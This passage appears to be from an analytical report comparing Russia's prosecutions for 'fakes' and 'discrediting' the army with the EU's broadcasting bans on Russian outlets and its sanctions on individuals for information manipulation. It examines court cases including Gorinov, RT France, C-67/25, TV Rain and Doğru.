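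In other cases the army supplied the evidence that a statement was false. The opposition politician Vladimir Kara-Murza told members of the Arizona House of Representatives in March 2022 that Russia was bombing hospitals and schools and using cluster munitions. The Moscow City Court ruled this false, citing a document in which the General Staff of the armed forces stated that "Russia was not at war with Ukraine" and that its troops had used no prohibited methods. Kara-Murza was sentenced to 25 years, the longest part of it for treason over other speeches.

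Nikita Chernichkin, from Ryazan, wrote in comments that Russian soldiers were killing women and children. The evidence against him included a Defence Ministry message that reports of looting, killings and attacks on civilian buildings "do not correspond to reality". His lawyers offered the appeal court a ruling from another Russian case with information about crimes individual soldiers had committed in the war zone, but the court refused to admit it. In its *Кассационное определение* (2025), the Supreme Court of Russia agreed that the ruling was irrelevant to the facts to be established. Chernichkin had confessed, apologised publicly and sent aid to the troops. He still received five years on this charge, and six in total with two others, one for calls to terrorism.

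### Gorinov, Yashin and Orlov

Gorinov's charges listed the allegedly false statements he and a fellow councillor made at the meeting in March 2022. They had called the operation a war, said that Russia meant to seize Ukrainian territory and end Ukraine's independence, said that children were dying every day because of the fighting, and described Russia's actions as those of a "fascist state". Of these, only the claim about children's deaths is a plain matter of fact. Gorinov had put the number at about 100. The charge gave no other figure, but stated that the remarks did not match the Defence Ministry's official position in its briefings of 24 and 26 February.

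Police had arrested Gorinov at an anti-war protest on 24 February, and he was in jail until 11 March. According to Meduza (2022), he told the court that he hadn't followed the briefings because he was in jail. He could have looked them up in the four days before the meeting, but nothing in the charge suggests that he did.

The court heard the prosecution's witnesses behind closed doors. According to Mediazona's *Do you still need this war?* (2022), one of them, a young man, had watched a recording of the meeting and felt offended because both his grandfathers had fought against fascism. The judge cited his testimony in the verdict and dismissed three defence witnesses as "subjective". On 19 September 2022 an appeal court cut the seven-year sentence by one month. Eleven days later, President Vladimir Putin announced the annexation of four Ukrainian regions, which was strong evidence for the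 claim about seizing territory.

Ilya Yashin had sat on the same district council. In a YouTube stream on 7 April 2022, he discussed the killings in Bucha and gave both Moscow's and Kyiv's accounts, according to Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Russian politician Ilya Yashin sentenced to 8.5 years in prison for ‘fakes’* (2022). The prosecution said that he had "affirmatively stated under the guise of reliable information" that Russian soldiers were killing civilians there (quoted in Amnesty International, 2022), despite "knowing" that Russia was taking measures to maintain peace and security in Ukraine (Meduza, 2022). That was the government's stated purpose, and even someone who accepted it couldn't infer from it who had killed the people in Bucha.

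In December 2022 a Moscow court sentenced Yashin to eight and a half years. His lawyers argued on appeal that nobody had proved the information false, but another court upheld the sentence a year later, according to Meduza's *Cassation court upholds Russian opposition politician Ilya Yashin’s sentence for ‘fakes’* (2023). He left prison on 1 August 2024, when Russia exchanged him, Kara-Murza and others for Russians held in the West.

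The same exchange freed Oleg Orlov, a co-founder of the human rights organisation Memorial, whom a court had convicted of repeated discrediting. He had posted an essay in Russian on Facebook called "They Wanted Fascism and They Got It". Meduza's *Better to take risks than to self-destruct bit by bit* (2023) reported that the prosecution hired two sets of experts to prove that the essay was critical. According to the Kharkiv Human Rights Protection Group, one pair consisted of a maths teacher and a translator, who lacked the professional skills for a linguistic assessment. A court first fined Orlov, but after a retrial in February 2024 he received two and a half years in prison.

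Gorinov was not part of the exchange, although The Moscow Times (2024) reported that his supporters had hoped he would be. Political Prisoners Memorial recorded no exchange in 2025 of political prisoners who held only Russian citizenship.

### How many people

By May 2024, the Russian monitoring group OVD-Info had counted 935 criminal cases over anti-war statements, 296 of them under Article 207.3, and 9,495 administrative cases, most of them for discrediting. An undated and apparently slightly earlier OVD-Info count, published by the news site Dosh, included 172 people prosecuted under the criminal article on discrediting. Most people charged over the war were therefore accused of discrediting, which does not require a false statement, and the penalty was a fine.

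Political Prisoners Memorial's *Political Repression and Political Prisoners in Russia in 2025* (2026) lists 398 people prosecuted under Article 207.3 from 2022 to 2025. At least 169 of these prosecutions date from 2022, when spreading false information about the army was the most common political charge in Russia. By 2025 it was no longer among the ten most common charges, the tenth of which had 62 defendants. All these figures are minimums, because monitors learn of many cases late or never.

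The fall does not mean that Russia has become more tolerant. Prosecutors increasingly use the laws on terrorism and extremism against speech, as they did in Gorinov's second case, over his conversations in a prison hospital. Political Prisoners Memorial counts 788 people charged with inciting or justifying terrorism over the same four years. There were 451 such cases in the first quarter of 2026, 28 per cent more than a year earlier, according to Interior Ministry figures in Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Political prosecutions in Russia rose by a third in early 2026* (2026). Some of these defendants may have called for violence, and the totals don't show how many only criticised the war. Cases may also have fallen because fewer people speak out. OVD-Info recorded 285 convictions under laws restricting speech in 2025, a fifth fewer than the year before, according to Russia.Post.

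Defendants have almost no prospect of acquittal. Political Prisoners Memorial's *Four Years into the Full-Scale War* (2026) counts at least 4,029 people charged in political cases connected with the war, a total that also includes people charged with crimes such as treason and sabotage. The Insider's *Russia is persecuting more than 4,000 people in politically motivated cases* (2026) reports that courts had reached 2,730 verdicts in these cases by 18 February 2026, with no acquittals.

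Counting the cases has become riskier. In April 2026 a Russian court banned the Memorial movement as extremist. According to Human Rights Without Frontiers (2026), one of the court's grounds was that participants had been convicted of inciting terrorism and discrediting the army.

### Russia's justification

Russian officials defend the law as protection against information attacks in wartime. Agapov and Dulkina (2024), who work at the prosecutors' university in Moscow and a regional prosecutor's office, describe fakes as attacks on state, public and military security that misinform society and turn opinion against the army. When the Constitutional Court refused to hear Gorinov's complaint, it held that people may still express opinions about the armed forces as long as they do not deliberately spread false information, according to OVD-Info (2025).

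States have a real interest in preventing the spread of false information during a war. A forged evacuation order, for example, could send civilians into shelling. Some of the statements that Russian courts punished may also have been wrong. A Russian court sentenced the artist Aleksandra Skochilenko to seven years in prison for replacing price tags in a St Petersburg supermarket with anti-war messages, one of which said that 4,300 Russian soldiers had died in the first three days of the invasion. That figure came from the Ukrainian government and may well have been too high. A court could have examined whether it was accurate and whether she believed it.

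But the prosecutions don't fit the justification very well. If the aim were to protect the public from falsehoods, courts would want the best evidence of what was true, yet in Orlovsky's case they rejected UN reports on the events he had described. The courts also didn't require evidence of danger. Russia told the UN Working Group that about 43,000 people had watched the recording of Gorinov's council meeting, but gave no example of resulting harm.

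The promised freedom of opinion also gave Gorinov little protection. According to the unnamed source who brought his case to the Working Group, the appeal judges accepted that he had expressed opinions but held this irrelevant because the opinions did not match the government's official position. The offence of discrediting openly punishes opinions. The Working Group pointed out that the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights requires states to prohibit propaganda for war, and wrote that punishing a call to end a war "would turn the Covenant on its head".

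### The Strasbourg judgment

On 11 February 2025, the European Court of Human Rights ruled on the laws in a case that combined more than 160 applications from Novaya Gazeta, the television channel Dozhd and individual Russians and Ukrainians. It held that Russia had violated Article 10 of the European Convention on Human Rights, which protects freedom of expression. The judgment became final on 11 May.

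The Court objected mainly to how Russian authorities decided what was false. They had "automatically classified any information contradicting official accounts" as fake news, whatever its source or possible accuracy. In cases about alleged war crimes, the Russian courts had relied exclusively on official denials and had not considered whether the speaker acted in good faith. The judges also noted that Russian courts had punished people for posts made before 4 March 2022 that were still online after that date. They concluded that the measures were part of "a broader campaign to suppress dissent".

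The Ukrainian journalist Dmytro Gordon's application was a harder case because he had said of Russian soldiers, "kill them all without mercy", and the Court accepted that states have wide latitude over speech that glorifies violence. It still found a violation, because the Russian courts had not considered the context, including the bombardment of Ukraine.

The applicants also argued that the terms "discrediting" and "knowingly false information" were too vague for people to know what was forbidden. The Court expressed "serious doubts" about the wording but left the question open because the restrictions failed the test of necessity. The vagueness argument is much stronger for discrediting than for false information. Article 207.3 already requires that the information be false and that the speaker know it, and more exact wording would not protect anyone as long as courts accept the army's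 denial as proof of both.

Russia sent the Court no arguments, so the judges had to reconstruct its aims from the decisions of Russian courts. The Council of Europe, to which the Court belongs, had ended Russia's membership in March 2022. Russia ceased to be bound by the Convention on 16 September 2022, and the Court could rule only on events before that date. Under a law of June 2022, Russian authorities do not carry out Strasbourg judgments that took effect after 15 March 2022, so this judgment has no legal force in Russia.

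## The European Union's bans on Russian outlets

The EU's bans on Russian outlets depend on who produced the content, so the EU does not have to allege that a particular statement was false, as Russian prosecutors do. On 1 March 2022, five days after the invasion began, the Council adopted Regulation 2022/350, which added Article 2f to Regulation 833/2014, an existing set of sanctions against Russia.

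### How Article 2f works

The article forbids "operators" to broadcast any content by the outlets on an attached list, or to enable, facilitate or otherwise contribute to its broadcast. The means of broadcast it lists include cable, satellite, internet providers, video platforms and apps. A second paragraph suspends the outlets' broadcasting licences and distribution contracts. The first list consisted of Sputnik and five editions of RT (Kukava, 2022, *Temporary Prohibition of Broadcasting of RT France in the EU*). By 2025 it had grown to 32 outlets, according to RUSI.

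The Council considers an outlet's content when it decides whether to list it. The preamble gives two reasons for listing: the Russian leadership controls the outlets, and they carry propaganda supporting the invasion. Once an outlet is listed, the ban covers all its content, whether true or false, so nobody has to examine individual items.

Article 2f bans broadcasting RT's content, but it doesn't forbid anyone to watch RT or repeat its claims. A German politician can tell a German channel that NATO provoked the war, but the channel can't broadcast RT's interview with her on the same subject. The best argument for the bans is that they leave the claims themselves legal. This makes them much narrower than Russia's Article 207.3, which makes the statement itself a crime. It also means that the preamble's word "disinformation" describes the Council's reason for acting better than it describes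 what is banned.

### RT France before the General Court

RT France, a French-language channel that had been on air since 2017, sued the Council within a week. The General Court, the lower of the EU's two courts, assigned the case to a Grand Chamber of 15 judges. It was the Grand Chamber's first ruling under an expedited procedure, according to the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release *The Grand Chamber of the General Court dismisses RT France’s application* (2022). In *RT France v Council of the European Union* (2022), the General Court rejected all of the channel's arguments on 27 July.

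RT France argued that only the French media regulator, Arcom, could punish a channel for its editorial content. The judges answered that the EU treaties give the Council broad discretion over foreign policy sanctions. They regarded propaganda campaigns as part of modern warfare, and the ban as one measure in a package of sanctions meant to end the invasion. They added that no national regulator could have taken the channel off the air across the EU at once.

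The practical point about national regulators is sound, but the bans moved the decision from media regulators, which are supposed to be independent of governments, to the Council, which consists of government ministers. The main safeguard left is judicial review, which in this case came after the ban. The Council hadn't heard RT France before banning it. The judges excused this because of the urgency, noting that in the first days people had expected the war to be short. They also held that a hearing could not have changed what the channel had already broadcast.

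The evidence of Russian control was strong. A Moscow association funded almost entirely by the Russian state owned all the channel's shares, and the RT group's editor-in-chief had spoken of using it as an "information arm" against the West in wartime. RT France replied that the French broadcaster France 24 also receives state money and that Arcom had never sanctioned RT France. But it could not answer when the judges asked whether any law or public document guaranteed its independence from the group.

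As evidence that RT France had spread propaganda, the Council submitted articles from before the invasion and programmes from its first four days. Guests called the attack defensive, and one said Russia had no intention of annexing Ukraine. Another called the attack "a police operation", and the presenter did not react. RT France submitted clips with opposing views, but the judges found that these didn't balance its coverage as a whole.

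The judges concluded that the channel had broadcast selected information, some of it "manifestly false or misleading". They quoted the guests at length but didn't establish which of the quoted statements were false. Several were judgements about blame of the kind Mearsheimer makes. The judges also counted the channel's vocabulary against it, including its use of "special military operation" instead of "war". Word choice is reasonable evidence of whose line a channel follows, but poor evidence of falsehood. Russian investigators had also treated word choice as a matter of truth when they listed the word "war" among Gorinov's allegedly false statements.

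In assessing proportionality, the judges considered several milder measures, such as a ban in some countries only, a ban on certain types of content, or a warning banner. They held that nobody could realistically filter a rolling news channel and that a banner would have had little effect. Their reasoning is convincing for live television but less so for recorded videos, which someone can watch before deciding whether to remove them. Article 2f bans recordings too, so the UN Human Rights Committee's view that restrictions on websites should target specific content is a serious objection to the online part of the ban.

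The evidence of harm was also thin. The judges accepted that RT France's coverage was likely to have a significant harmful effect on public opinion, but the judgment contains no audience figures and no evidence that viewers changed their minds. It would be unreasonable to demand a study in the first week of a war, but the Council could have commissioned one by the third or fourth year. The judges spent only one paragraph on the public's right to receive information, holding that if the Council could stop the broadcasts, it could certainly limit people's access to them. But a viewer may want access to learn what Moscow is telling its supporters, even without believing it.

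The strongest part of the judgment rests on the Covenant's clause against "any propaganda for war", and doesn't depend on the statements being false. The General Court read the clause as covering repeated and concerted statements in support of an ongoing illegal war, "especially" when they come from an outlet that the aggressor controls. The UN Working Group also cited the clause in Gorinov's defence.

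However, the word "especially" means that state control strengthens the case but isn't strictly a condition, so a government could apply the same reading to a private citizen who keeps defending the invasion. The judges did not go that far. They tied their conclusion to RT France's links with the Russian state and to the "extraordinary context" of the first days of the war.

The judges held that the ban left the essence of free expression intact, partly because it was temporary and reversible. It was due to expire on 31 July 2022 unless the Council renewed it. RT France could still carry out research and interviews in the EU and broadcast outside the EU.

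According to the preamble, the ban should last until the aggression ends "and until" Russia and its outlets stop their propaganda against the EU. RT France said this set no clear limit. The judges read the two conditions as cumulative, meaning that both the aggression and the propaganda had to continue for the ban to remain justified. This reading favors the channel, since the sentence reads more naturally as keeping the ban in place until both have stopped.

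But the day before the judgment, as Kukava notes, the Council had extended the ban to 31 January 2023. It was still in force in July 2026. The Council must keep renewing the ban, and a court can review each renewal, but calling it temporary makes little difference to a channel that has been off the air for more than four years.

### Who counts as an operator

After the General Court's case about a state-funded broadcaster, the next important case concerned three private individuals in Germany. The CJEU's *Case C-67/25* (2026), a judgment of 2 July 2026 by the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, sets out the facts. Prosecutors in Saarbrücken accuse the three of posting videos from RT's German channel, RT DE, on a blog on four occasions in 2023. The website was free to read but asked for donations, and two of the three received about €60,000 in 16 months. German law punishes breaches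 of the broadcasting ban with three months to five years in prison, and with at least one year if the person acted professionally.

Article 2f applies to "operators", which the regulation doesn't define. In its FAQ guidance, the European Commission had limited the ban to people and bodies "exercising a commercial or professional activity". The Saarbrücken court couldn't tell whether a site funded by donations met that description, so it asked the Court of Justice.

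The Court of Justice held that an operator is anyone directly or indirectly responsible for making the content available to the public, whether or not they earn anything from it. The Court first noted that most language versions of Article 2f say only "operators", while another article of the same regulation, on liquefied natural gas, says "economic operators". It inferred that the Council would have written "economic operators" in Article 2f if it had meant only those.

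The Court also reasoned that exempting unpaid websites would undermine the purpose of the ban, since their owners could freely spread the propaganda that the Council wanted to stop. It added that donations make it harder to trace who funds a site and so could hide foreign influence. One defendant had argued that isolated posts of negligible reach should not count. The Court rejected this too, because people could then evade the ban by cutting broadcasts into short pieces.

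The judges said that the Commission's guidance was a working document with no legal force and that it added a condition the regulation doesn't contain. Maya Lester, a British sanctions barrister, highlighted this disagreement between the Court and the Commission in Global Sanctions' *European Court of Justice interprets ‘operator’ in Russia Reg 833 broadcast prohibition* (2026). She also noted that the Court had followed the reasoning of its Advocate General, who gives a non-binding opinion before the judges rule.

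The ruling is a reasonable reading of the text, but it creates a problem of legality. Someone who posted RT videos as a hobby in 2023, after reading the Commission's guidance, could have believed in good faith that the ban didn't apply to them. Prosecutors in Saarbrücken called the meaning of "operator" self-evident, but the court there, a chamber that specialises in economic offences, found that it left room for reasonable doubt. The General Court had itself written in 2022 that the ban could work only by binding "economic operators", and the 2026 judgment doesn't discuss that passage.

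The Court's formal answer covers a person who runs a website on donations. Its reasoning probably also covers a pensioner who posts a single RT video on a public page. The judgment doesn't address whether the ban applies to a media researcher who posts a clip to refute it, or whether a company whose chatbot reproduces RT's content is an operator. It also doesn't settle the dispute over *Die Weltwoche*, because the case concerned videos, not a translated article.

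Nothing in the judgment suggests that the three Germans had Russian money or instructions. People with no known ties to the Russian state now risk prison under a ban that the General Court had justified by an outlet's ties to that state. The Court of Justice did not weigh this against their freedom of expression, but the question from Saarbrücken concerned only the meaning of one word. The CJEU's press release, *The prohibition on broadcasting content from the channel Russia Today* (2026), notes that the German court still has to decide the case. The three also remain free to express the same opinions in their own words.

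### TV Rain in Latvia

RT France had wanted a national regulator to judge it, but the experience of TV Rain (Dozhd in Russian) suggests that a national regulator can also be severe. TV Rain is an independent Russian channel that opposes the war, and was one of the applicants who later won the case against Russia in Strasbourg. It went into exile after the invasion. In June 2022 Latvia's media regulator, the National Electronic Mass Media Council (NEPLP), licensed it to broadcast from Riga. At the same time, Interfax-Ukraine reported, the regulator banned channels registered in any country that threatens another's territorial integrity.

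TV Rain held its Latvian licence for six months. In early December 2022, the presenter Alexey Korostelyov said on air that the channel had "helped" Russian soldiers having difficulties during mobilisation, according to Meduza's *Latvian court overturns decision to revoke TV Rainʼs broadcasting license* (2025). TV Rain disowned the remark and fired him. The Latvian regulator fined the channel €10,000 for calling the Russian army "our army" and for showing a map with Crimea as part of Russia, as ERR News' *Russian independent TV Rain (Dozhd) loses license in Latvia* reported. On 6 December, four days after announcing the fine, the regulator revoked the licence on grounds of national security and public order. It also planned to ask YouTube to block the channel in Latvia, according to European Pravda's *Latvia Revokes Licence for Dozhd (Rain) TV Channel* (2022).

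The regulator's grounds were mixed. *Russian independent TV station Dozhd loses Latvian broadcasting license* (Chmielewski, 2022) lists criticism of Latvia's internal affairs, breaches of labour law, a lack of broadcasts in Latvian, and narratives that reflected the Russian government's view. The remark about helping soldiers was a legitimate concern, because a state that borders Russia has good reason to stop a local channel from collecting supplies for the invading army. The lack of Latvian broadcasts might justify a warning but has little to do with national security. Criticism of the government's domestic policy is dissent. The regulator made the complaint about narratives against a channel that had fled Russia because it contradicted the official view.

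The regulator argued that, given television's importance in informing the public, revoking the licence was the only legal measure that could limit the harm, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory, a Council of Europe body that tracks media law. That argument is hard to accept because the regulator had just issued a fine and hadn't waited to see whether it worked. In ARTICLE 19's *Latvia*, a group of press freedom organisations expressed "serious concern" and asked the regulator not to enforce its decision until a court had reviewed it. The channel called the decision "unfair and disproportionate", according to the Free Russia Forum's *Court in Riga upholds decision to revoke Rain’s broadcasting license* (2023).

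Latvian courts have disagreed about the revocation of TV Rain's licence. On 4 July 2023 a court in Riga upheld it as the most appropriate way to prevent threats to national and public interests, according to a statement by the regulator, NEPLP. An appeal court annulled the revocation in July 2025, two and a half years after the channel lost its licence (Novaya Gazeta Europe's *Latvian court annuls decision to strip Dozhd of broadcast licence* (2025)). By then TV Rain had moved to the Netherlands, which licensed it in January 2023. NEPLP's chairman, Ivars Āboliņš, promised to appeal and wrote that the channel "will not return to Latvia", according to The Moscow Times' *Latvian Court Overturns License Revocation of Exiled Russian TV Channel Dozhd* (2025).

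The regulator appealed to the Senate of Latvia's Supreme Court, but the Senate had still not formally opened proceedings by mid-April 2026, according to *Supreme Court confirms broad powers of media regulator* (Bondarev, 2026). In March 2026, however, the Senate had ruled on another of the regulator's decisions in a way that may help the regulator. That decision, made in the second week of the invasion, removed 18 channels belonging to the Russian company Gazprom-Media from Latvian television. The channels showed comedy, films, sport and children's programmes, among other things, but no news or current affairs.

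A regional court had found that the regulator exceeded its authority, because under Latvian law at the time, foreign sanctions against a channel's owners were not a ground for removing it. The Senate overturned that judgment, holding that in exceptional circumstances connected with Russia, the regulator may use its powers even where the specific provision doesn't precisely allow it. That ruling is hard to reconcile with the legality condition.

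In the Supreme Court of Latvia's *Lieta Nr. A420178222, SKA-98/2026* (2026), the Senate still required courts to check how precisely, effectively and proportionately the regulator had used its powers, and it sent the case back to the regional court. The dispute also concerned channels ultimately owned by a sanctioned Russian bank, and Chmielewski doesn't list such ownership among the grounds against TV Rain.

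Russia has treated TV Rain far more harshly. The authorities had declared it a "foreign agent" before it received its Latvian licence. In November 2026 the media regulator Roskomnadzor demanded that YouTube, TikTok and Telegram block the channel for breaking the law on foreign agents, according to Radio Svoboda's *РКН потребовал заблокировать "Дождь" на YouTube, в TikTok и Telegram*. That month the Justice Ministry also listed the channel's Latvian entity as an "undesirable" organisation, the state news agency RIA Novosti (2026) reported. Taking part in the activities of such an organisation is a crime whether or not the person says anything false. By 30 November the authorities had opened a criminal case on that charge against one of the channel's presenters, Nadezhda Metalnikova, according to the Russian newspaper Vedomosti (2026).

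## European sanctions on individuals for information manipulation

The outlet bans do not stop a commentator from repeating RT's arguments in his own words. Since 8 October 2024, however, the Council of the EU has been able to freeze his bank account for doing so if it concludes that he is supporting Russian information manipulation. In October 2026 the Council extended these sanctions until 9 October 2027 (Council of the EU, *Russia’s hybrid activities*, 2026). By then the list held 80 people and 20 organisations (The Brussels Times, *EU extends sanctions for Russia-linked hybrid threats to 2027*, 2026). Some were listed for reasons unrelated to speech, because the same rules cover sabotage, cyberattacks and interference in elections.

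### What the Council has to show

Two legal acts make up the regime. *Council Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (Council of the EU, 2024) obliges member states to impose a travel ban and an asset freeze. A regulation of the same date makes the freeze apply directly to banks, employers and everyone else in the EU. Both acts use practically the same criteria for listing a person.

The current listing criteria date from 20 May 2025. Under the Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2025/964* (2025), the Council can list anyone "responsible for, implementing, supporting, benefiting from, involved in or facilitating" certain "actions or policies attributable to the Government of the Russian Federation". These must undermine or threaten democracy, the rule of law, stability or security, in the EU or elsewhere, and take one of eight forms, such as violent demonstrations, sabotage or "the use of information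 manipulation and interference". Indirect support is enough, and the Council can also list people "associated with" someone who meets these criteria.

This wording does not require a false statement, and none of the acts defines disinformation. The Council of the EU's *Council Regulation (EU) 2024/2642* (2024) defines eight terms, including "claim", "funds" and "territory of the Union", but not "information manipulation and interference". Colneric and Miron (2025) point out in *Legal Opinion* that the word "disinformation" occurs only in recitals, the explanatory paragraphs that precede the binding articles. In one recital of *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/963* (2025), the Council of the EU accuses Russia of aiming "propaganda and disinformation" at European parties, minorities and refugees. In an October 2024 announcement, which IEU Monitoring (2024) reposted, the Council's press office wrote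 "coordinated disinformation" where the regulation has "coordinated information manipulation and interference". Anyone who read only the announcement would have thought that the Council had to show that something was false.

In May 2025 the Council deleted the word "coordinated" from both the decision and the regulation, so coordination is no longer an express condition. The old text required the manipulation to be coordinated, but didn't require the listed person to have coordinated anything with Moscow. Someone who regularly passed on posts from a Russian network of fake accounts could already have been "facilitating" such manipulation. But the Council did have to point to a coordinated operation, which the current text no longer requires.

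Other changes in May 2025 also widened the criteria. The 2024 regulation had covered actions or policies "by" the Russian government, and the amended one covers those "attributable to" it, which fits proxies better. The Council added people "involved in or facilitating" such actions. It also gave itself the power to ban further media outlets under this regime. On any reading, the criteria still require a connection with the Russian state, and disputes over individual listings are mostly about how weak that connection can be.

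### From a proposal to a frozen account

A member state or the EU's High Representative for foreign affairs, Kaja Kallas, proposes adding a person to the sanctions list. The Council must agree unanimously, so a single government can block a listing. If none does, the Council publishes the name in the Official Journal with a statement of reasons, usually a paragraph or two. It sends the reasons to the person, or publishes a notice if it has no address for them.

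The person can respond only after their assets are frozen. The usual justification is that a warning would give people time to move their money, which is as true of commentators as of oligarchs. This explains why the Council can freeze assets first, but not why the freeze should last for a year or more before a judge has examined the reasons.

Under the freeze, banks must block whatever the person owns, and nobody may make "funds or economic resources" available to the person, directly or indirectly. This ban stops an employer from paying a salary and a publisher from paying royalties. Member states must also refuse the person entry and transit, although they do not have to turn away their own citizens.

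National authorities may release frozen money for food, rent, medicine, taxes and legal fees, among other things, "under such conditions as they deem appropriate", but the regulation doesn't oblige them to. Cautious banks will tend to block too much, because member states must penalise breaches of the freeze, while a bank that wrongly freezes an account in good faith is liable only if it was negligent.

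The Council must review a listing if the person submits observations or if someone presents substantial new evidence, and it must review the whole list at least every 12 months. The person can also ask the General Court to annul the listing. In the Kadi case, about a Saudi businessman on a terrorism list, the Court of Justice held in 2013 that the EU has to prove its reasons if the person disputes them. It added that one well-founded reason can be enough to uphold a listing, even if the others fail.

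A person's assets stay frozen while they challenge the sanctions in court, and may stay frozen even if they win. In September 2026 the General Court annulled two decisions that had kept Oleg Tkach, a former Russian senator, on a sanctions list, but he remained on it, according to Meduza's *EU court overturns 2024 and 2025 sanctions decisions against former Russian senator* (2026). An annulment applies only to the decisions the person challenged, and the Council may have adopted others since.

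### Hüseyin Doğru

Hüseyin Doğru, a journalist born in Germany and living in Berlin, founded Red, an English-language video outlet that has since closed. The Council put him on its sanctions list on 20 May 2025, the same day it deleted the word "coordinated". In the Official Journal, the Council of the EU (2025) recorded him as a Turkish citizen with an address in Istanbul. That October, the Council of the EU (2025) replaced the entry and added his German nationality. The EU had therefore sanctioned one of its own citizens.

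The Council of the EU begins its reasons in *Council Decision amending Decision (CFSP) 2024/2643* (2025) with Red's owner, a company in Istanbul that Doğru represents, and alleges ties between Red and Russian state media. Its other reasons concern Red's coverage of Gaza and the protests in Germany. According to the text in OpenSanctions, a public database of sanctions entries, Red "systematically spread false information on politically controversial subjects" to create ethnic, political and religious discord, mainly among Germans. The Council says Red did this partly by spreading Hamas's narratives. It also alleges that Red's staff coordinated with people who had violently occupied a German university, and published images of the vandalism as an exclusive.

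The Council thus accuses Doğru of falsehood and intent, though its criteria require neither, and it identifies no false report in its statement of reasons. Its most specific accusation is the one about the university. Reporters often arrange exclusive access to people who are breaking the law, and if Red's staff had helped plan the damage, German prosecutors could have charged them. In a speech delivered in his absence at an event for members of the European Parliament, Doğru said that nobody had ever charged him. The German government hadn't allowed him to travel to the event.

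The alleged ties to Russia matter most, because without them this would be a dispute about Gaza. Doğru admits that he worked for Redfish, a project funded by Ruptly, a video agency of the RT group, but says he stopped after the invasion of Ukraine. That work connects him to Russian state money, but it doesn't show who paid for Red. The *Berliner Zeitung* (2026), in a report that the Russian state outlet InoSMI translated, wrote that European authorities had presented no public evidence of his links to Moscow. According to Doğru, the "evidence package" he received consisted of a few tweets from his own account and Red's. The Council has not published a payment record, which would be much stronger evidence than tweets.

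In a letter of 1 September 2025, EU officials stood by the allegations and refused to revise the listing. The Turkish outlet Harici reported in *EU upholds sanctions against journalist Hüseyin Doğru over alleged Russian ties* that Doğru then published the justification, although he understood that this was prohibited. On 15 October 2026 he wrote on X that the Council had refused again. He didn't publish the Council's letter, and the *Berliner Zeitung* could not confirm its contents.

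Germany's central bank allowed Doğru €506 a month to support a family of five, including three small children, and his own bank sometimes blocked even that. His wife's account was also frozen until an administrative court in Cologne ruled in her favour in urgent proceedings. He has said that another bank froze his mother's savings. The authorities regard donations to him, including food, as attempts to evade the sanctions. The regulation defines economic resources as assets that someone could use "to obtain funds, goods or services", and groceries for his family fit that definition poorly.

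Doğru has sued the Council in the General Court (Case T-429/25). Under the expedited procedure, RT France got its judgment less than five months after it sued. Doğru had been on the sanctions list for almost 17 months when he announced the second refusal.

### Jacques Baud and Xavier Moreau

Jacques Baud is a retired Swiss army colonel who analysed Warsaw Pact forces for the Swiss secret services in the 1980s and later worked for the United Nations. He lives in Brussels, and his videos criticising Western policy on Ukraine have millions of views on YouTube. On 15 December 2025, the Council of the EU put him and Xavier Moreau, a former French paratroop officer, on its sanctions list in *Council Decision (CFSP) 2025/2572* (2025).

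The Council accuses both Moreau and Baud of acting "as a mouthpiece for pro-Russian propaganda", according to Brussels Signal's *European geopolitical analysts sanctioned for claiming Ukraine and NATO triggered Russian reaction* (2025). It also accuses them of spreading conspiracy theories, for example that Ukraine orchestrated its own invasion to join NATO. Moreau has lived in Moscow for years, has held Russian citizenship since 2013 and runs a centre for political and strategic analysis there. Baud, by contrast, says he has "never received a single cent from Russia".

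The Council has a better argument that the conspiracy theory is false than Ukraine's Center for Countering Disinformation had against Mearsheimer. Russia decided to invade, and anyone who says Kyiv arranged it is making a claim about events and ought to have evidence. Baud replies that the Council misread him. Swissinfo's *EU extends sanctions against Jacques Baud* reported his explanation that he was referring to a 2019 interview with Oleksiy Arestovych, who later advised President Zelensky. An interview predicting that a NATO application would bring on a Russian attack couldn't support the claim as the Council words it, because predicting an attack is different from arranging one. Whether Baud made that claim therefore depends on his exact words, which the Council's reasons don't quote.

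Baud's supporters made a similar complaint in an *Open Letter* to Kallas and António Costa, the president of the European Council. They object that the reasons cite no identifiable sources, no verifiable facts and no evidence of coordination. The first two objections are fair. The third is weaker, because since May 2025 the Council has not had to show that the manipulation was coordinated.

When the Council extended Baud's listing in October 2026, it changed the legal grounds without explanation. The original grounds concerned Russian conduct that undermined or threatened Ukraine's stability or security. Swissinfo reported that the new grounds add that this conduct undermines democracy, and that they mention only an unnamed "third country". The Council now also accuses Baud of supporting an attack on democracy, but its specific allegations are still based on the same media contributions and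 the same disputed remark.

Baud can still publish, but he can't freely access his pension. A humanitarian exemption reopened his Belgian account from mid-March to the end of June 2026, after which he lost access again. He had applied for a new exemption in early May. The Belgian authorities granted it five months later, but it had not taken effect by mid-October. He also says he can't leave Belgium. Every country bordering it is in the EU and has to refuse him entry, so he has no lawful way home to Switzerland by land without a special exemption.

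In March 2026 Baud asked the General Court to annul his listing. Moreau also sued, in Case T-170/26, but the court dismissed his action because he filed it too late. EU law normally allows two months for such a challenge, plus a short extension, and a court does not examine the evidence if the deadline was missed. The dismissal therefore does not show whether the Council had sound reasons for listing either man.

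### Euromore

On 21 April 2026 the Council sanctioned two organisations, including the media platform Euromore. Euromaidan Press' *EU's hybrid threats sanctions list grows to 88 names* reported that the EU regards Euromore as part of an informal Russian propaganda network that adapts Russian messages for European audiences. The Council calls the platform an "unofficial media relay" that amplifies and recycles Russian narratives and disinformation, and says it repeatedly publishes content challenging the legitimacy of EU institutions.

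The Council has good grounds if Euromore takes its material from Russian state bodies by arrangement and hides this from its readers, whatever the articles contain. Investigators could test this by looking for shared staff, payments or articles that appear on Euromore before their supposed source has published them. The addition about legitimacy is a weaker ground. Many Europeans, including some members of the European Parliament, think the European Commission has too little democratic authority. This opinion is no more manipulative when a pro-Russian website shares it, and sharing it is not evidence that the website works for Russia. Citing it in the statement of reasons gives other critics of the EU cause to wonder what separates them from Euromore.

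### The legal opinion and the Council's defence

The most detailed case against these sanctions is the *Legal Opinion* of 31 October 2025 by Ninon Colneric, a former judge of the EU's Court of Justice, and Alina Miron, a professor of international law at the University of Angers. Two German members of the European Parliament, Michael von der Schulenburg and Ruth Firmenich, commissioned the opinion, and von der Schulenburg published it on his website. Both were elected for Sahra Wagenknecht's party, which opposes arming Ukraine. The European Parliament disclaims responsibility for the document. Like the Council's defence, the opinion comes from one side of the dispute, though that does not make its reasoning wrong.

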